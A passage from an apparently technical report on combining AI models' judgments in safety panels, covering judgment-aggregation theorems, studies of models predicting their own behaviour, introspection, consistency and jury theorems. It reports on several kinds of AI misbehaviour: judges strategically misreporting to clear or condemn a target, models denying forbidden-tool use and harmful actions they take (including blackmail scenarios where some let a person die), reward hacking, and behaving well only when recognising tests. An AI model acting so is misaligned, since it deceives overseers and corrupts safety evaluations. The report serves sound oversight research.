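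The theorems use six conditions. Four are familiar, though they now cover answers of any kind: universality (another name for universal domain), collective rationality, anonymity and issuewise independence. The other two are:

- *Pairwise neutrality*: suppose the judges are divided between two complete sets of answers. If a certain group of supporters is enough for the first set to win, the same group would be enough for the second.

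- *Reinforcement monotonicity*: the group's answers stay the same if another judge adopts them.

No rule meets all six conditions if the problem is non-simple (Theorem 1). Any non-manipulable rule that satisfies universality also satisfies issuewise independence and reinforcement monotonicity (Theorem 2). It follows that no non-manipulable rule satisfies universality, collective rationality, anonymity and pairwise neutrality for a non-simple problem (Theorem 3).

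Theorem 2 is easy to see for yes-or-no questions. Suppose independence fails, so that a judge can flip the verdict on "both" by changing only its answer on p. If its sincere answers lead to a verdict on "both" that it disagrees with, it can get the verdict it agrees with by misreporting p. If extra support could turn a yes into a no, a supporter would gain by hiding its support.

For probabilities, averaging satisfies every condition except reinforcement monotonicity. If half the judges answer 10 percent and half answer 20 percent, the average is 15 percent, but if a judge then moves from 10 to 15, matching the group's answer, the average rises. For other quantities, the averages can also be inconsistent, such as when one quantity is the product of two others. The unanimity rule fails only pairwise neutrality. Two judges who answer no-no-no defeat one who answers yes-yes-yes, but two who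 answer yes-yes-yes don't defeat one who answers no-no-no. The rule is also non-manipulable, because independence and monotonicity are enough to ensure this for yes-or-no judgments. Dietrich and List find the four conditions in Theorem 3 hard to give up, but a safety panel has a reason to give up neutrality if it considers a missed danger worse than a false alarm.

### Judges with a stake in the report

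Some judges may care about the outcome. A developer's own model might judge that developer's next product, or a system might expect the report to affect its own release. Theorem 3 implies that if the panel insists on those four conditions, such a judge will sometimes be able to change the verdict on one claim by misreporting its judgments on other claims.

But even a non-manipulable rule offers limited protection. Dietrich and List consider a judge who wants the group to agree with its sincere opinion. A system with a stake may want the panel to clear the target whatever it believes, and it can answer yes to everything. No rule that depends on the judges' answers can prevent that. Independence and monotonicity do ensure that a system can't use its answer on p to affect the verdict on "both", and that rejecting a claim never helps that claim pass.

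Under the unanimity rule, how much harm a biased judge can do depends on the direction of its bias. One system can't clear a target that any other judge rejects, but it can condemn any target by itself. The rule is therefore better suited to a panel that may include the target's allies than to one that may include its rivals. Dietrich and List note that under the premise-based rule, nobody can manipulate the verdicts on the premises. This may be enough if the developer mainly wants to know about p and q and uses "both" only as a summary.

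A judge that has an opportunity to manipulate also won't necessarily use it. In the 2023 paper, Dietrich and List point out that the judge must know enough about the others' answers, be able to work out which lie would help, and be willing to tell it. They add that lying may damage a judge's reputation, especially if the group has discussed the question first. A developer can hide the answers by questioning each system separately, but copies of one model may predict each other's answers quite well. Separate questioning also removes the discussion in which a judge might have to defend its answer.

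### Can probabilities prevent manipulation?

Probabilities remove the need for a dictator, so one might hope that they also remove the problem of manipulation. The 2023 theorem shows that they don't. Suppose the panel assigns a probability to every combination of its claims, and the claims include more than one that could be either true or false, apart from negations. Then no rule meets all of these conditions:

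- No judge can manipulate the group's probability for any claim.
- If all the judges have the same probabilities, the group adopts them.
- No judge is a dictator.

The theorem assumes neither anonymity nor neutrality. To prove it, Dietrich and List first show that non-manipulability implies independence and reinforcement monotonicity. Only weighted averages satisfy both independence and the second condition, by the result of Aczél and Wagner and of McConway. But if a judge with only part of the weight switches from a different opinion to the group's probability, the average changes, which violates monotonicity. One judge must therefore have all the weight.

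For yes-or-no judgments, a similar theorem by the same pair covers every agenda that meets the chain condition. The agenda of p, q and "both" doesn't meet it, so the theorem doesn't apply to the unanimity rule on that agenda.

For a single claim and its negation, the panel can use the median if the number of judges is odd. A judge below the median can't pull it down by reporting an even lower number. With more claims, Dietrich and List suggest a partial solution, which is to take the median for each premise and calculate the rest as if the premises were independent. In the example, the medians are 80 percent for p and 60 percent for q, which gives 48 percent for "both". No judge can manipulate the first two numbers, but the third depends on independence, which is doubtful because a target that fails on direct requests may well be more likely to fail on split ones.

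No judge can manipulate the lowest-value rule on this small agenda. The panel's probability for p is the lowest that any judge gives, so a judge who gives a higher probability can't raise the panel's, and no judge gives a lower one. The same is true of q and "both". This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the panel doesn't assign probabilities to every combination.

The rule of taking the lowest answer fails if the panel must also report how likely the target is to refuse at least one form of the request every time. The lowest answer to that question is System C's 70 percent, but the panel's other numbers, 40, 30 and 20 percent, imply 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 percent.

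## Twelve models asked to predict their own behaviour

The rules in the last section can make a panel's report consistent, but whether the report is true depends on the answers that go into it. Blandfort and Pawar measured how accurate models' answers about themselves are by comparing each model's predictions about its own behaviour with what it did. They then checked whether predictions that use no special knowledge of that model would have been just as accurate.

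### How the test worked

The study used nine behavioural evaluations. Six cover demographic bias, factual knowledge, giving in to a user who disagrees (sycophancy), earning more points by choosing an answer the model believes is wrong (reward hacking), using forbidden tools under pressure, and lying under pressure. Two use a simulated airline help desk to measure how often an agent breaks the airline's policy and how often it passes the customer to a human. In the last evaluation, an agent whose goals are threatened has the chance to blackmail someone, leak documents or let a person die.

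Each evaluation has several conditions, such as the academic subjects in the sycophancy evaluation. For each subject, Blandfort and Pawar measured how often the model gave up a correct answer when a user insisted on a different one, and the model had to predict this rate. The score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A correlation of +1 means the two rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means the predictions don't help tell the riskier conditions from the safer ones. A model that predicts the same rate for every condition scores 0, even if that rate is right on average.

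There were twelve entries from six laboratories. Six were small or mid-sized models. The other six came from three larger models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested with and without step-by-step reasoning.

Blandfort and Pawar tried fifteen ways of predicting the rates. In some, they asked the model about itself, giving it more or less information. In others, which served as controls, they asked it what capable AI agents in general would do, used other models' answers about themselves, or used only other models' measured behaviour. If a model has special knowledge of itself, asking it about itself should work better than asking it about AI agents in general.

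### Taking the self out of the question

| What the prediction is based on | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| *A description of the situation* | |
| The model's answer about itself | +0.04 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| *The model's measured rates in other conditions* | |
| The model's answer about itself | +0.19 |
| Another model's answer about it | +0.28 |
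| *The exact test questions* | |
| The model's answer about itself | +0.24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves | +0.35 |
| *No answers at all* | |
| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

Extra information improves the predictions, but asking the model about itself does not. When the models see the exact questions, the difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is within the margin of error, so the general question does about as well as the personal one. The +0.35 comes from averaging several models' answers, which tends to cancel random errors and may explain part of its lead.

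A fairer comparison is whether a model's answers about itself match its own behaviour better than they match other models' behaviour. The answers correlate at +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at +0.25 with that of other models, a self-advantage of only +0.02. In the trial data, the advantage had seemed larger for forbidden tools and factual knowledge, but this pattern disappeared in the final test. Blandfort and Pawar had written down thirteen predictions beforehand, and the prediction of this pattern was one of three that failed.

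The models don't all behave alike, so each had some behaviour of its own to predict. The share of reliable variation that is specific to one model ranges from about 4 percent for factual knowledge, where most models do badly on the same subjects, to about 97 percent for the airline's policy. A failure to find self-knowledge therefore means much more for the airline's policy than for factual knowledge, where there was little model-specific behaviour to predict.

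The study found one small effect in favour of self-prediction. Self-predictions based on the exact questions still add a correlation of +0.12 after controlling for what other models' behaviour predicts, mainly for demographic bias and sycophancy. Blandfort and Pawar point out that a model could achieve this just by reading the questions well. Their results weaken the case for giving each system authority over claims about itself, at least those about how it tends to behave.

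### A bias in the model's favour

Models predict different rates for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that saw only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves. When they saw the exact questions, the difference was 9 points. On factual knowledge, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves, so they don't simply give lower numbers whenever they are asked about themselves.

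Models denied the most serious behaviour most strongly. When asked about using forbidden tools, every model gave the same flat denial in every condition. In the evaluation with blackmail and leaks, models predicted rates near zero even when shown the full scenario, but some let a person die in up to 85 percent of runs.

Part of the explanation may be that models understand "would you" differently from "would a typical assistant". Blandfort and Pawar found that the first question tends to produce a statement of policy ("I would not") and the second an estimate of frequency. When models saw the exact questions, they answered zero for themselves and above zero for AI agents in general in 27 percent of cases, and the reverse in 3 percent. A developer who asks a system what it would do may therefore get an answer about what it should do.

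Describing the behaviour more precisely can make this worse. One Gemini model predicted an average reward-hacking rate of 75 percent from a vague description, but zero when told that the behaviour meant picking a wrong answer for points. Models do better when they have to say which of two situations is more likely to lead them to act in a certain way, because they can't deny both. Their answers to these questions correlated with their behaviour at +0.22.

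### Larger models and extra training

On the four evaluations that allow a fair comparison, the larger models' self-reports were only 0.02 better than the smaller models', with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17, which is too wide to rule out a modest improvement. But the larger models' predictions based on the exact questions matched the smaller models' behaviour about as well as the larger models' own, so any improvement seems to come from being better at predicting AI systems in general.

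Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict how much more readily they endorse a statement when the endorsing answer is "yes" than when it is "no". For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the correlation rose from −0.17 to about +0.72. But training also changed the behaviour, by about 5 percentage points in Gemma 4 and 27 in Llama 3.3, so a trained model may partly describe how it behaved before training. The developer could measure the new behaviour and train the model again, but the behaviour could then change again. The improvement also didn't generally carry over to other kinds of behaviour.

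Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge most of the study's limits themselves. It covers nine public evaluations and only low-effort reasoning. In the longer agent tasks, models saw only the opening situation, so their wrong predictions may reflect a failure to foresee how the conversation would develop rather than a lack of self-knowledge. Some of the larger models never misbehaved in the most serious scenarios, so there was no variation in their behaviour to predict. The experiments also can't show whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test, and they can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

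### Predicting a single reply

The best evidence for self-knowledge concerns narrower questions. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, define introspection as knowledge that comes from a model's internal states and not from its training data. They trained one model to predict features of its own replies to hypothetical prompts and a second model to predict the first model's replies, and the first model did better. When the researchers changed the first model's behaviour, its predictions changed to match.

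Blandfort and Pawar repeated this kind of training with 30,000 examples of tasks such as predicting the second word of a reply. Llama 3.3's accuracy on new prompts rose from 46 to 74 percent, but its predictions of how often it would do something across many situations hardly improved, with the correlation moving from +0.18 to +0.19. They hypothesise that a model's internal state while it reads a prompt already contains information about its next reply, but that no single state contains a rate across many situations for the model to use.

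Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, report an advantage without special training. Their benchmark has four tasks, and models may not reason step by step:

- predict a particular word, up to the tenth, of a coming reply;
- predict which option the model would choose in an ethical dilemma if it could reason first;
- identify which of five similar questions produced one of the model's own answers;
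- give clues to a secret word, which a fresh copy of the model then has to guess.

On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, and a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time. The ethical dilemmas are the most relevant task for claims about what a system would do. GPT-5.2's predictions matched the choices it made after reasoning more closely than its immediate answers did. The clue game is weaker evidence because two copies of a model share word associations and can succeed without any self-knowledge, and because almost every model scored above 90 percent.

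A developer might therefore learn something useful by asking a model "What would you reply to this prompt?", though running the prompt would usually be easier and more reliable. Developers most need self-reports about situations that are hard to stage, and questions about those situations are closer to the ones on which Blandfort and Pawar's models did badly.

### Reporting an internal state

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether a model can notice what is happening inside it. Lindsey recorded the internal activity that a concept produces, such as text in capital letters. He then added this activity to the model's own during an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20 percent of the time at the best settings. According to *Mechanisms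 of Introspective Awareness* (2026), they almost never reported an injected thought when there was none.

Lindsey counts a report as introspective awareness only if it meets four criteria. The report must be accurate, it must depend on the internal state it describes, and the model must not have inferred it from reading its own output. The model must also represent the state internally before describing it, which Lindsey tested only indirectly. The models often reported the injection before it could have affected their words, which is evidence that they met the third criterion. Lindsey stresses that the models still usually fail.

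What the models detect is less clear. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes work by Lederman and Mahowald in which models could detect that something was unusual but often made up what it was. *Latent Introspection* (2026), which finds the same kind of detection in open models, discusses a further objection from another experiment, in which models couldn't reliably tell a change to their internal activity from a matching change to the text they were reading. The models may therefore detect in a general way that something is odd without having access to their own thoughts.

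*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* counts only privileged access as introspection. Someone who reads a thermometer to find out whether they have a fever isn't introspecting, because anyone else could read it just as easily. In the experiments, models tried to report their temperature, a setting that controls how randomly they pick words. Models asked to write a "crazy" sentence nearly always reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting was. They were no better at judging the temperature used for their own sentences than for other models' sentences, and did no better than guessing on either.

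The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on privileged access mixed. It looks mixed partly because the experiments test different things. A model could detect an unusual internal state and predict its next word, yet be unable to predict how often it would break a rule at work. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes testing for self-knowledge by checking whether a model's decision and its report about that decision use the same internal computations. Such a test could help distinguish a true self-report from a lucky guess about AI systems in general.

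### Stated preferences and intentions

A model's preferences might be a better guide to its behaviour than its own predictions. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models to compare 72 possible recipients of donations. Two ways of asking gave almost the same rankings. In separate conversations, the models' advice to users about donations closely followed these preferences, with rank correlations from 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they liked less.

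The effect appeared mostly in advice. On a reading test in which correct answers would earn money for a recipient, two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one showed signs of the opposite, and two showed no clear effect. On complex agent tasks, Slama and colleagues found no effect. The strong match between preferences and advice isn't very surprising, because "Which do you prefer?" is close in meaning to "Which should I give to?" Blandfort and Pawar add that, without a comparison with other models, such a match may reflect tastes that AI assistants share.

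Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked eleven models about specific intentions, such as playing a card game cautiously, and then tested them. For risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, the correlation between stated intentions and behaviour averaged +0.40 when the questions and the test were in the same conversation, about as high as for people. When the test took place in a new conversation, the correlation disappeared for sycophancy. Broad personality questions predicted almost nothing. Models tend to act consistently with what they have just said in the same conversation, but a deployed system usually hasn't answered a questionnaire first.

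In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) designed questions about habits typical of AI systems, such as refusing too often or adding unwanted disclaimers. The models' answers correlated with human ratings of their behaviour at only 0.09 on average, with wordiness a partial exception at 0.40. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) notes a similar problem in people, whose answers about imagined moral choices are often a poor guide to what they do.

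### What would you have decided if you hadn't known?

A tester can easily check some conditional claims about a model by creating the situation that the "if" describes. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave two models decisions such as whether to approve a loan, with the applicant's race and gender mentioned in some versions and left out of others. They measured how strongly each model leaned towards "yes" as the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no".

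Knowing the applicant's race and gender moved GPT-4.1's answers by an average of 3.85 on this scale. Christian and Mazor then showed it the full version and asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's race and gender. These answers were 9.24 away from those it gave when it didn't know. For the smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, the two distances were 1.34 and 5.46. Both models' answers to the conditional question were further from the decisions they made without that information than their ordinary decisions were.

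A fresh copy of the model can provide the right answer because it doesn't know what the tester has removed. When Christian and Mazor let GPT-4.1 send questions to such a copy, it consulted the copy in 35 percent of the cases where they asked what it would have decided. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) uses the same kind of check to test whether a model can propose a change to a text that would reverse its verdict. The model judges the changed text in a new conversation. The paper concludes that such proposals are unreliable.

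This means some "would" claims don't belong on a panel's agenda. If a developer can easily run the system in the situation in question, the result is better evidence than the judges' opinions, including the system's own.

### Are a model's answers consistent with each other?

The theorems assume that each judge submits a rational judgment set. If judges contradict themselves, even a safe rule can produce a contradictory result. Majority voting is normally safe on the earlier agenda about deleting a file and switching off the log. But if two of three systems say that an agent could do both and also that it could not delete a file, the majority judgment contains the same contradiction. A dictatorship has the same problem if the dictator is inconsistent.

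Small error rates on single questions can produce many contradictions. Take the claims that a target always refuses a direct request, always refuses a split one, and always refuses both. Suppose all three are true, and that a judge answers each question correctly 90 percent of the time, with independent errors. The judge's three answers then contradict each other about 25 percent of the time. (This calculation is original to this report.)

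Early tests of hypothetical questions gave poor results. Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023), in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, call a model *hypothetically consistent* if its answer to "What would you say to this prompt?" matches what it says when it gets the prompt. They asked four versions of GPT-3 to pick which of five continuations of a text was their own. The three smaller versions did no better than guessing (20 percent), and the largest was right 26 to 37 percent of the time. GPT-4 did better in a further test. These models are several generations old.

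Models also contradicted themselves on questions about "must" and "might". Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that even the best models they tested made inconsistent judgments. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that GPT-4 accepted one form of argument with "must" but rejected the matching form with "might". These judgments contradict each other because "might" and "must" are linked in the same way as "possibly" and "necessarily".

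More recent models still have trouble with some wordings. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 gave consistent answers to equivalent questions 86 percent of the time in ordinary propositional logic and 84 percent for fallacies involving conditionals, but only 50 percent for nested negations. A panel's questionnaire should therefore avoid nested negations such as "Is it false that the agent could not delete the file?"

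Andrieu and Sileo (2026), in *Same Formulas, Different Semantics*, tested whether models respect the frame that a question describes. For example, suppose a signal is active now. From every situation we can reach, can we reach one in which the signal is active? The answer is yes if we can always go back the way we came, but it can be no if going back may be impossible. Andrieu and Sileo gave five models 160 pairs of problems that differ only in one such rule and have opposite correct answers. A model scored only if it got both problems in a pair right.

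Without step-by-step reasoning, four of the five models scored between 2.5 and 25 percent, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 65 percent. Someone who looked only at the rule could score 50 percent. The scores were low largely because models gave the same answer under both rules. With reasoning, DeepSeek V4 Flash improved from 4.4 to 88.1 percent on the same problems. A developer who puts modal questions to a panel should therefore let the judges reason first.

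The question should also state the frame, which is the rule for what can follow what. When Andrieu and Sileo left this rule out, the models often agreed, but their answers fitted different standard logics. Two judges can therefore give the same answer to one question while assuming different rules, and their disagreement may appear only on another question.

*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) translates a model's three answers about a moral scenario into statements of modal logic and compares them in pairs, which would miss a three-way conflict like the one in the court example. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) comes closer to what the theorems require, because it tests whether all the answers to a group of linked questions can be true together. If they can't, it counts how many the model would have to change.

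A developer could make such a repair before combining the judges' answers, but more than one repair may be possible. If a judge says that a target always refuses direct requests, always refuses split ones, and doesn't always refuse both, changing any one of the three answers removes the contradiction. The repair program would then determine the judge's vote. It seems better to show the judge the contradiction and ask again.

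### "Could" and "never would"

A single failure proves that an agent could fail, but more runs without one can only lower the highest plausible failure rate, not prove that the agent would never fail.

Blandfort and Pawar's data contain a good example. In the evaluation with blackmail and leaks, they ran each model 20 times in each of 24 conditions. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never took the harmful action, with or without reasoning. But a model that took it in 14 percent of runs would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting through 20 runs without doing so. If we pool all 480 runs of one model in one setting, the same standard rules out an average rate above about 0.6 percent. (These and the following figures are original calculations that treat the runs as independent.)

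To rule out a rate of one in 10,000 by this standard, a tester would need about 30,000 runs without a failure. At that rate, a system would still fail about 100 times in a million similar requests. The result would also apply only to the situations tested. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which reports a gap between models' preferences and their behaviour, similarly cautions that goal-directed behaviour its tests didn't find could still appear in other settings or in future models. A model that recognises tests may also behave well in them and badly elsewhere.

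A tester can prove that a system would never do something by trying every situation, if the system can face only a few and its random draws are fixed. A proof about a simple program can also cover every input without running any. Neither method is realistic at present for a language model on the open internet. The weaker claim that an agent asks permission in at least 90 percent of runs is much easier to support. If the agent asks in all of 29 randomly chosen runs, the developer can accept this claim with 95 percent confidence.

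A claim that an agent "could" do something also needs checking, because the tester may have put the agent in a situation it would never meet in use or given it tools that the released version lacks, or the record of the run may be wrong. But these are questions about one event, and people can investigate them. Once they have confirmed the event, the developer can treat "the agent could do this" as a fixed fact that no judge may deny, as List does with the legal rule, and needn't put it to a vote.

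Self-reports can't replace such observations. In the evaluation of forbidden tools, every model always denied that it would use them, including the models that did, so a denial was no evidence of safety. An admission is a good reason to run a test, since it goes against the model's bias in its own favour, but only the test can show whether the system could do what it says. When Blandfort and Pawar changed the wording to get more admissions, the answers matched the models' behaviour less well.

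## Whether a panel of models is more reliable than one

When a developer can't stage a situation, the judges' answers may be the only evidence of what a system would do in it. Each answer may be unreliable, but a group can be right more often than any of its members. The classic argument for this is Condorcet's jury theorem, which goes back to the eighteenth century. AI judges are unlikely to meet its assumptions, and what a panel gains depends on how far they fall short. (The worked numerical examples that follow are original.)

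### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose each judge answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70 percent of the time, and the judges err independently. The majority of a three-judge panel is right when all three judges are right (34.3 percent of the time) or exactly two are (44.1 percent), for a total of 78.4 percent. With eleven judges, the majority is right about 92 percent of the time, and its accuracy approaches 100 percent as the panel grows.

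The theorem also implies that adding judges makes the majority less reliable when each judge is wrong more often than right. If each judge is right 40 percent of the time, the majority in a panel of three is right 35 percent of the time, and the majority in a panel of eleven is right 25 percent of the time.

Shared errors reduce the gain. Suppose that on some share of questions all the judges give the same answer, perhaps because they learned it from the same web page, and that this answer is also right 70 percent of the time. On the other questions they err independently. That share then equals the correlation between any two judges' errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the majority is right:

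| Correlation between errors | 3 judges | 11 judges | Very many judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4 | 92.2 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 88.0 |
| 0.75 | 72.1 | 75.5 | 77.5 |

With a correlation of 0.75, even an unlimited number of judges does worse than three independent ones.

### When contradictions disappear

In their 2026 paper, Dietrich and List extend the jury theorem to several linked questions and to numerical answers. The panel takes the median answer to each question, which for yes-or-no questions is the majority's verdict. Their Theorem 4 has three assumptions:

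- The judges err independently, given the facts.
- They all have the same chances of giving each answer.
- They are competent on every question. Whatever the facts are, each judge has a better than even chance of not answering too low, and a better than even chance of not answering too high.

For a yes-or-no question, the third assumption means that a judge is right more than half the time, both when the truth is "yes" and when it is "no". Under these assumptions, the panel's chance of being right on each question approaches 100 percent as the panel grows. True answers can't contradict each other, so the chance of a contradictory report approaches zero. A large enough panel of this kind could vote on each claim separately and hardly ever need one of the special rules.

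Competence on every question is a strong demand when one claim combines others. Take the target from the comparison of rules, and suppose that it really does always refuse both direct requests (p) and split ones (q). A judge who is right about p 70 percent of the time, and separately right about q 70 percent of the time, accepts "both" only 49 percent of the time. On that claim the judge is slightly worse than a coin toss. A large panel then tends to accept p, accept q and reject "both". The next table shows how often the majority contradicts itself about this target, in percent:

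| Judges | Each right 70 percent of the time on p and on q | Each right 80 percent of the time on p and on q |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 10 |
| 11 | 38 | 14 |
| 101 | 58 | 0.2 |

The threshold is about 71 percent, the square root of one half. It rises to about 79 percent if the target has to resist three forms of the request, so judges need to be more accurate when the safety checklist is longer.

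Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, prove a general result about how likely quota rules are to produce contradictions. In their model, an adversary chooses each judge's tendencies from a fixed set, and the judges' random errors are independent. Under mild conditions, the highest chance of a contradiction the adversary can cause is zero, shrinks exponentially with the number of judges, shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of that number, or doesn't shrink towards zero. Enlarging a panel therefore prevents contradictions only if its members are good enough.

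### Why reliability has a ceiling

Dietrich and List call the assumptions of Theorem 4 "very unrealistic". Judges often rely on the same evidence, which can mislead all of them at once. Theorem 5 allows for this by letting a judge's chance of being right depend on the situation, which includes everything that influences more than one judge. Once we hold the situation fixed, it is again plausible that the judges err independently.

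The judges then need only *tend* to be competent. A situation in which they are right 60 percent of the time must be at least as probable as one in which they are right 40 percent of the time, and the same must hold for 70 and 30 percent and every other pair that adds up to 100. Under this assumption, larger panels are still at least as reliable as smaller ones, but a panel's reliability has a limit below 100 percent unless the judges are competent in every situation.

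Suppose that nine situations in ten are ordinary, and each judge is right 75 percent of the time in them. The tenth is misleading, and each judge is right only 25 percent of the time. A single judge is then right 70 percent of the time overall. A majority of three is right 77.5 percent of the time and a majority of eleven about 87 percent, but no panel can exceed 90 percent. Adding judges lowers accuracy in the misleading situation, where a majority of eleven is right only 3 percent of the time.

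If a target model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, every judge that reads its clean test records may draw the wrong conclusion, whichever laboratory trained the judge. Choosing more varied judges doesn't help much when they all read the same records.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* distinguishes two conclusions people draw from Condorcet: that larger groups are more reliable, and that huge groups are infallible. Only the first holds under Theorem 5. The entry adds that some theorists reject the first as well, and derive theorems in which the best panel is limited in size and possibly small.

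### Judges who tend to deny

Majority voting is a poor choice if the judges lean towards one answer. Models, for example, tend to understate their own harmful behaviour. Suppose that three systems built on one model are each asked whether that model could reveal a password. Each answers yes with a probability of 30 percent if it could and 10 percent if it couldn't, and their errors are independent.

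| Rule | Real hazards detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ask one system | 30 percent | 10 percent |
| Majority of three | 21.6 percent | 2.8 percent |
| Any admission among three | 65.7 percent | 27.1 percent |

A majority vote of the panel detects fewer hazards than a single model does, because each model is right less than half the time when the hazard is real. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, when independent voters are each right less than half the time, the majority is less likely to be right than a single voter.

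Acting on any single admission detects three times as many hazards as majority voting but raises nearly ten times as many false alarms. If 100 out of 1,000 models have the hazard, the any-one rule finds about 44 more of them than majority voting and wrongly flags about 219 more safe models. It is the better rule if missing a hazard is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm. That condition seems clearly met for a model that could help to build a weapon, but it is debatable for one that could reveal one user's password.

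With more judges, the developer can do better than either rule. These are the results for eleven judges with the same tendencies:

| Admissions required | Real hazards detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 percent | 69 percent |
| 3 | 69 percent | 9 percent |
| 6 (majority) | 8 percent | 0.03 percent |

Requiring three admissions from eleven judges detects slightly more hazards than requiring one from three, with a third of the false alarms. With 101 judges and a threshold of 20, the panel would detect about 99 percent of hazards and raise false alarms about 0.2 percent of the time.

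The philosopher Berna Kilinc's *A skewed jury theorem* (2025) generalizes this. As Dietrich and List describe the result, a judge's chance of not answering too low and chance of not answering too high needn't both exceed one half, as long as they add up to more than 1 and the panel replaces the median with another quantile, chosen to offset the bias. For a yes-or-no question, this means choosing a different quota. In the example, the chance of reporting a real hazard is 0.3 and the chance of not reporting a false one is 0.9, which add up to 1.2. In a large panel, about 30 percent of the judges say yes if the hazard is real and about 10 percent if it isn't, so any threshold between these shares tells the two cases apart.

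This can fail in two ways. First, the models may tend to deny the same hazards. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, of the kind in the first table, the any-one rule with three models detects 51 percent of hazards instead of 66, and its false alarm rate falls to 20 percent. The second, worse failure is that no model ever admits the hazard. Every model in Blandfort and Pawar's study denied that it would use forbidden tools, so the chance of an admission was zero with or without the hazard. The chances of a correct answer in those two cases were therefore 0 and 1, which add up to exactly 1, and no quota could have extracted any information from the answers.

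### How often models make the same mistakes

Several recent studies measure how much models' errors overlap. These studies use quizzes, product labels and student essays, and none includes questions about the models' own behaviour.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models classify 1,000 items and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. The paper calculates the number of *effective votes* as n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation, which gives about 2.2 for the nine judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. A developer can't correct those 51 errors by changing the quota or the weights, because no judge gave the right answer.

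*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, found similar figures for 21 combinations of models and prompts. The average correlation between these judges was 0.36, so together they counted as 2.6 effective votes. By the formula, adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 2.8. Judges from the same model family had a correlation of 0.53, and judges from different families 0.34, so adding a model from a new family helps more than adding a new prompt.

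Even so, the panel in *SynthAVE* beat each of its members. A panel with "two effective votes" has an average vote that fluctuates as much as the average of two independent votes, but the panel can still be more accurate than two judges. In the first table, eleven judges with a correlation of 0.4 have 2.2 effective votes, but their majority is right about as often as that of five independent judges.

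A developer might hope to avoid shared errors by choosing judges from different laboratories. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open models from five families, which judged claims such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two". If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of r, the share of false claims that both accept is

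p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 20 percent of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 4 percent of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, that rises to 9.8 percent. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it to 8.2 percent, while lowering each model's error rate to 15 percent at the original correlation reduces it to 6.8 percent. Choosing a more accurate judge can therefore help more than choosing one from a different model family.

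In measurements by Gorbett and colleagues, pairing models from different families did little to reduce shared errors. They used *probes*, simple classifiers that read from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of probe, pairing across families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. Using probes instead of written answers reduced shared errors from 13.3 to 9.1 percent of false claims, but only because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers.

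On a task that calls for judgment, the correlations were much higher. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.78 after controlling for the human mark. All three models erred in the same direction on 63 percent of assignments, compared with 19 percent if their errors had been independent. They all gave weak work too many marks and strong work too few, and averaging can't remove an error that every model makes. The average was no more accurate than the best single model at any of the universities. Some of the shared error may lie in the human marks, since two human markers often disagree about the same essay, but that wouldn't explain why the models used a narrower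 range of marks.

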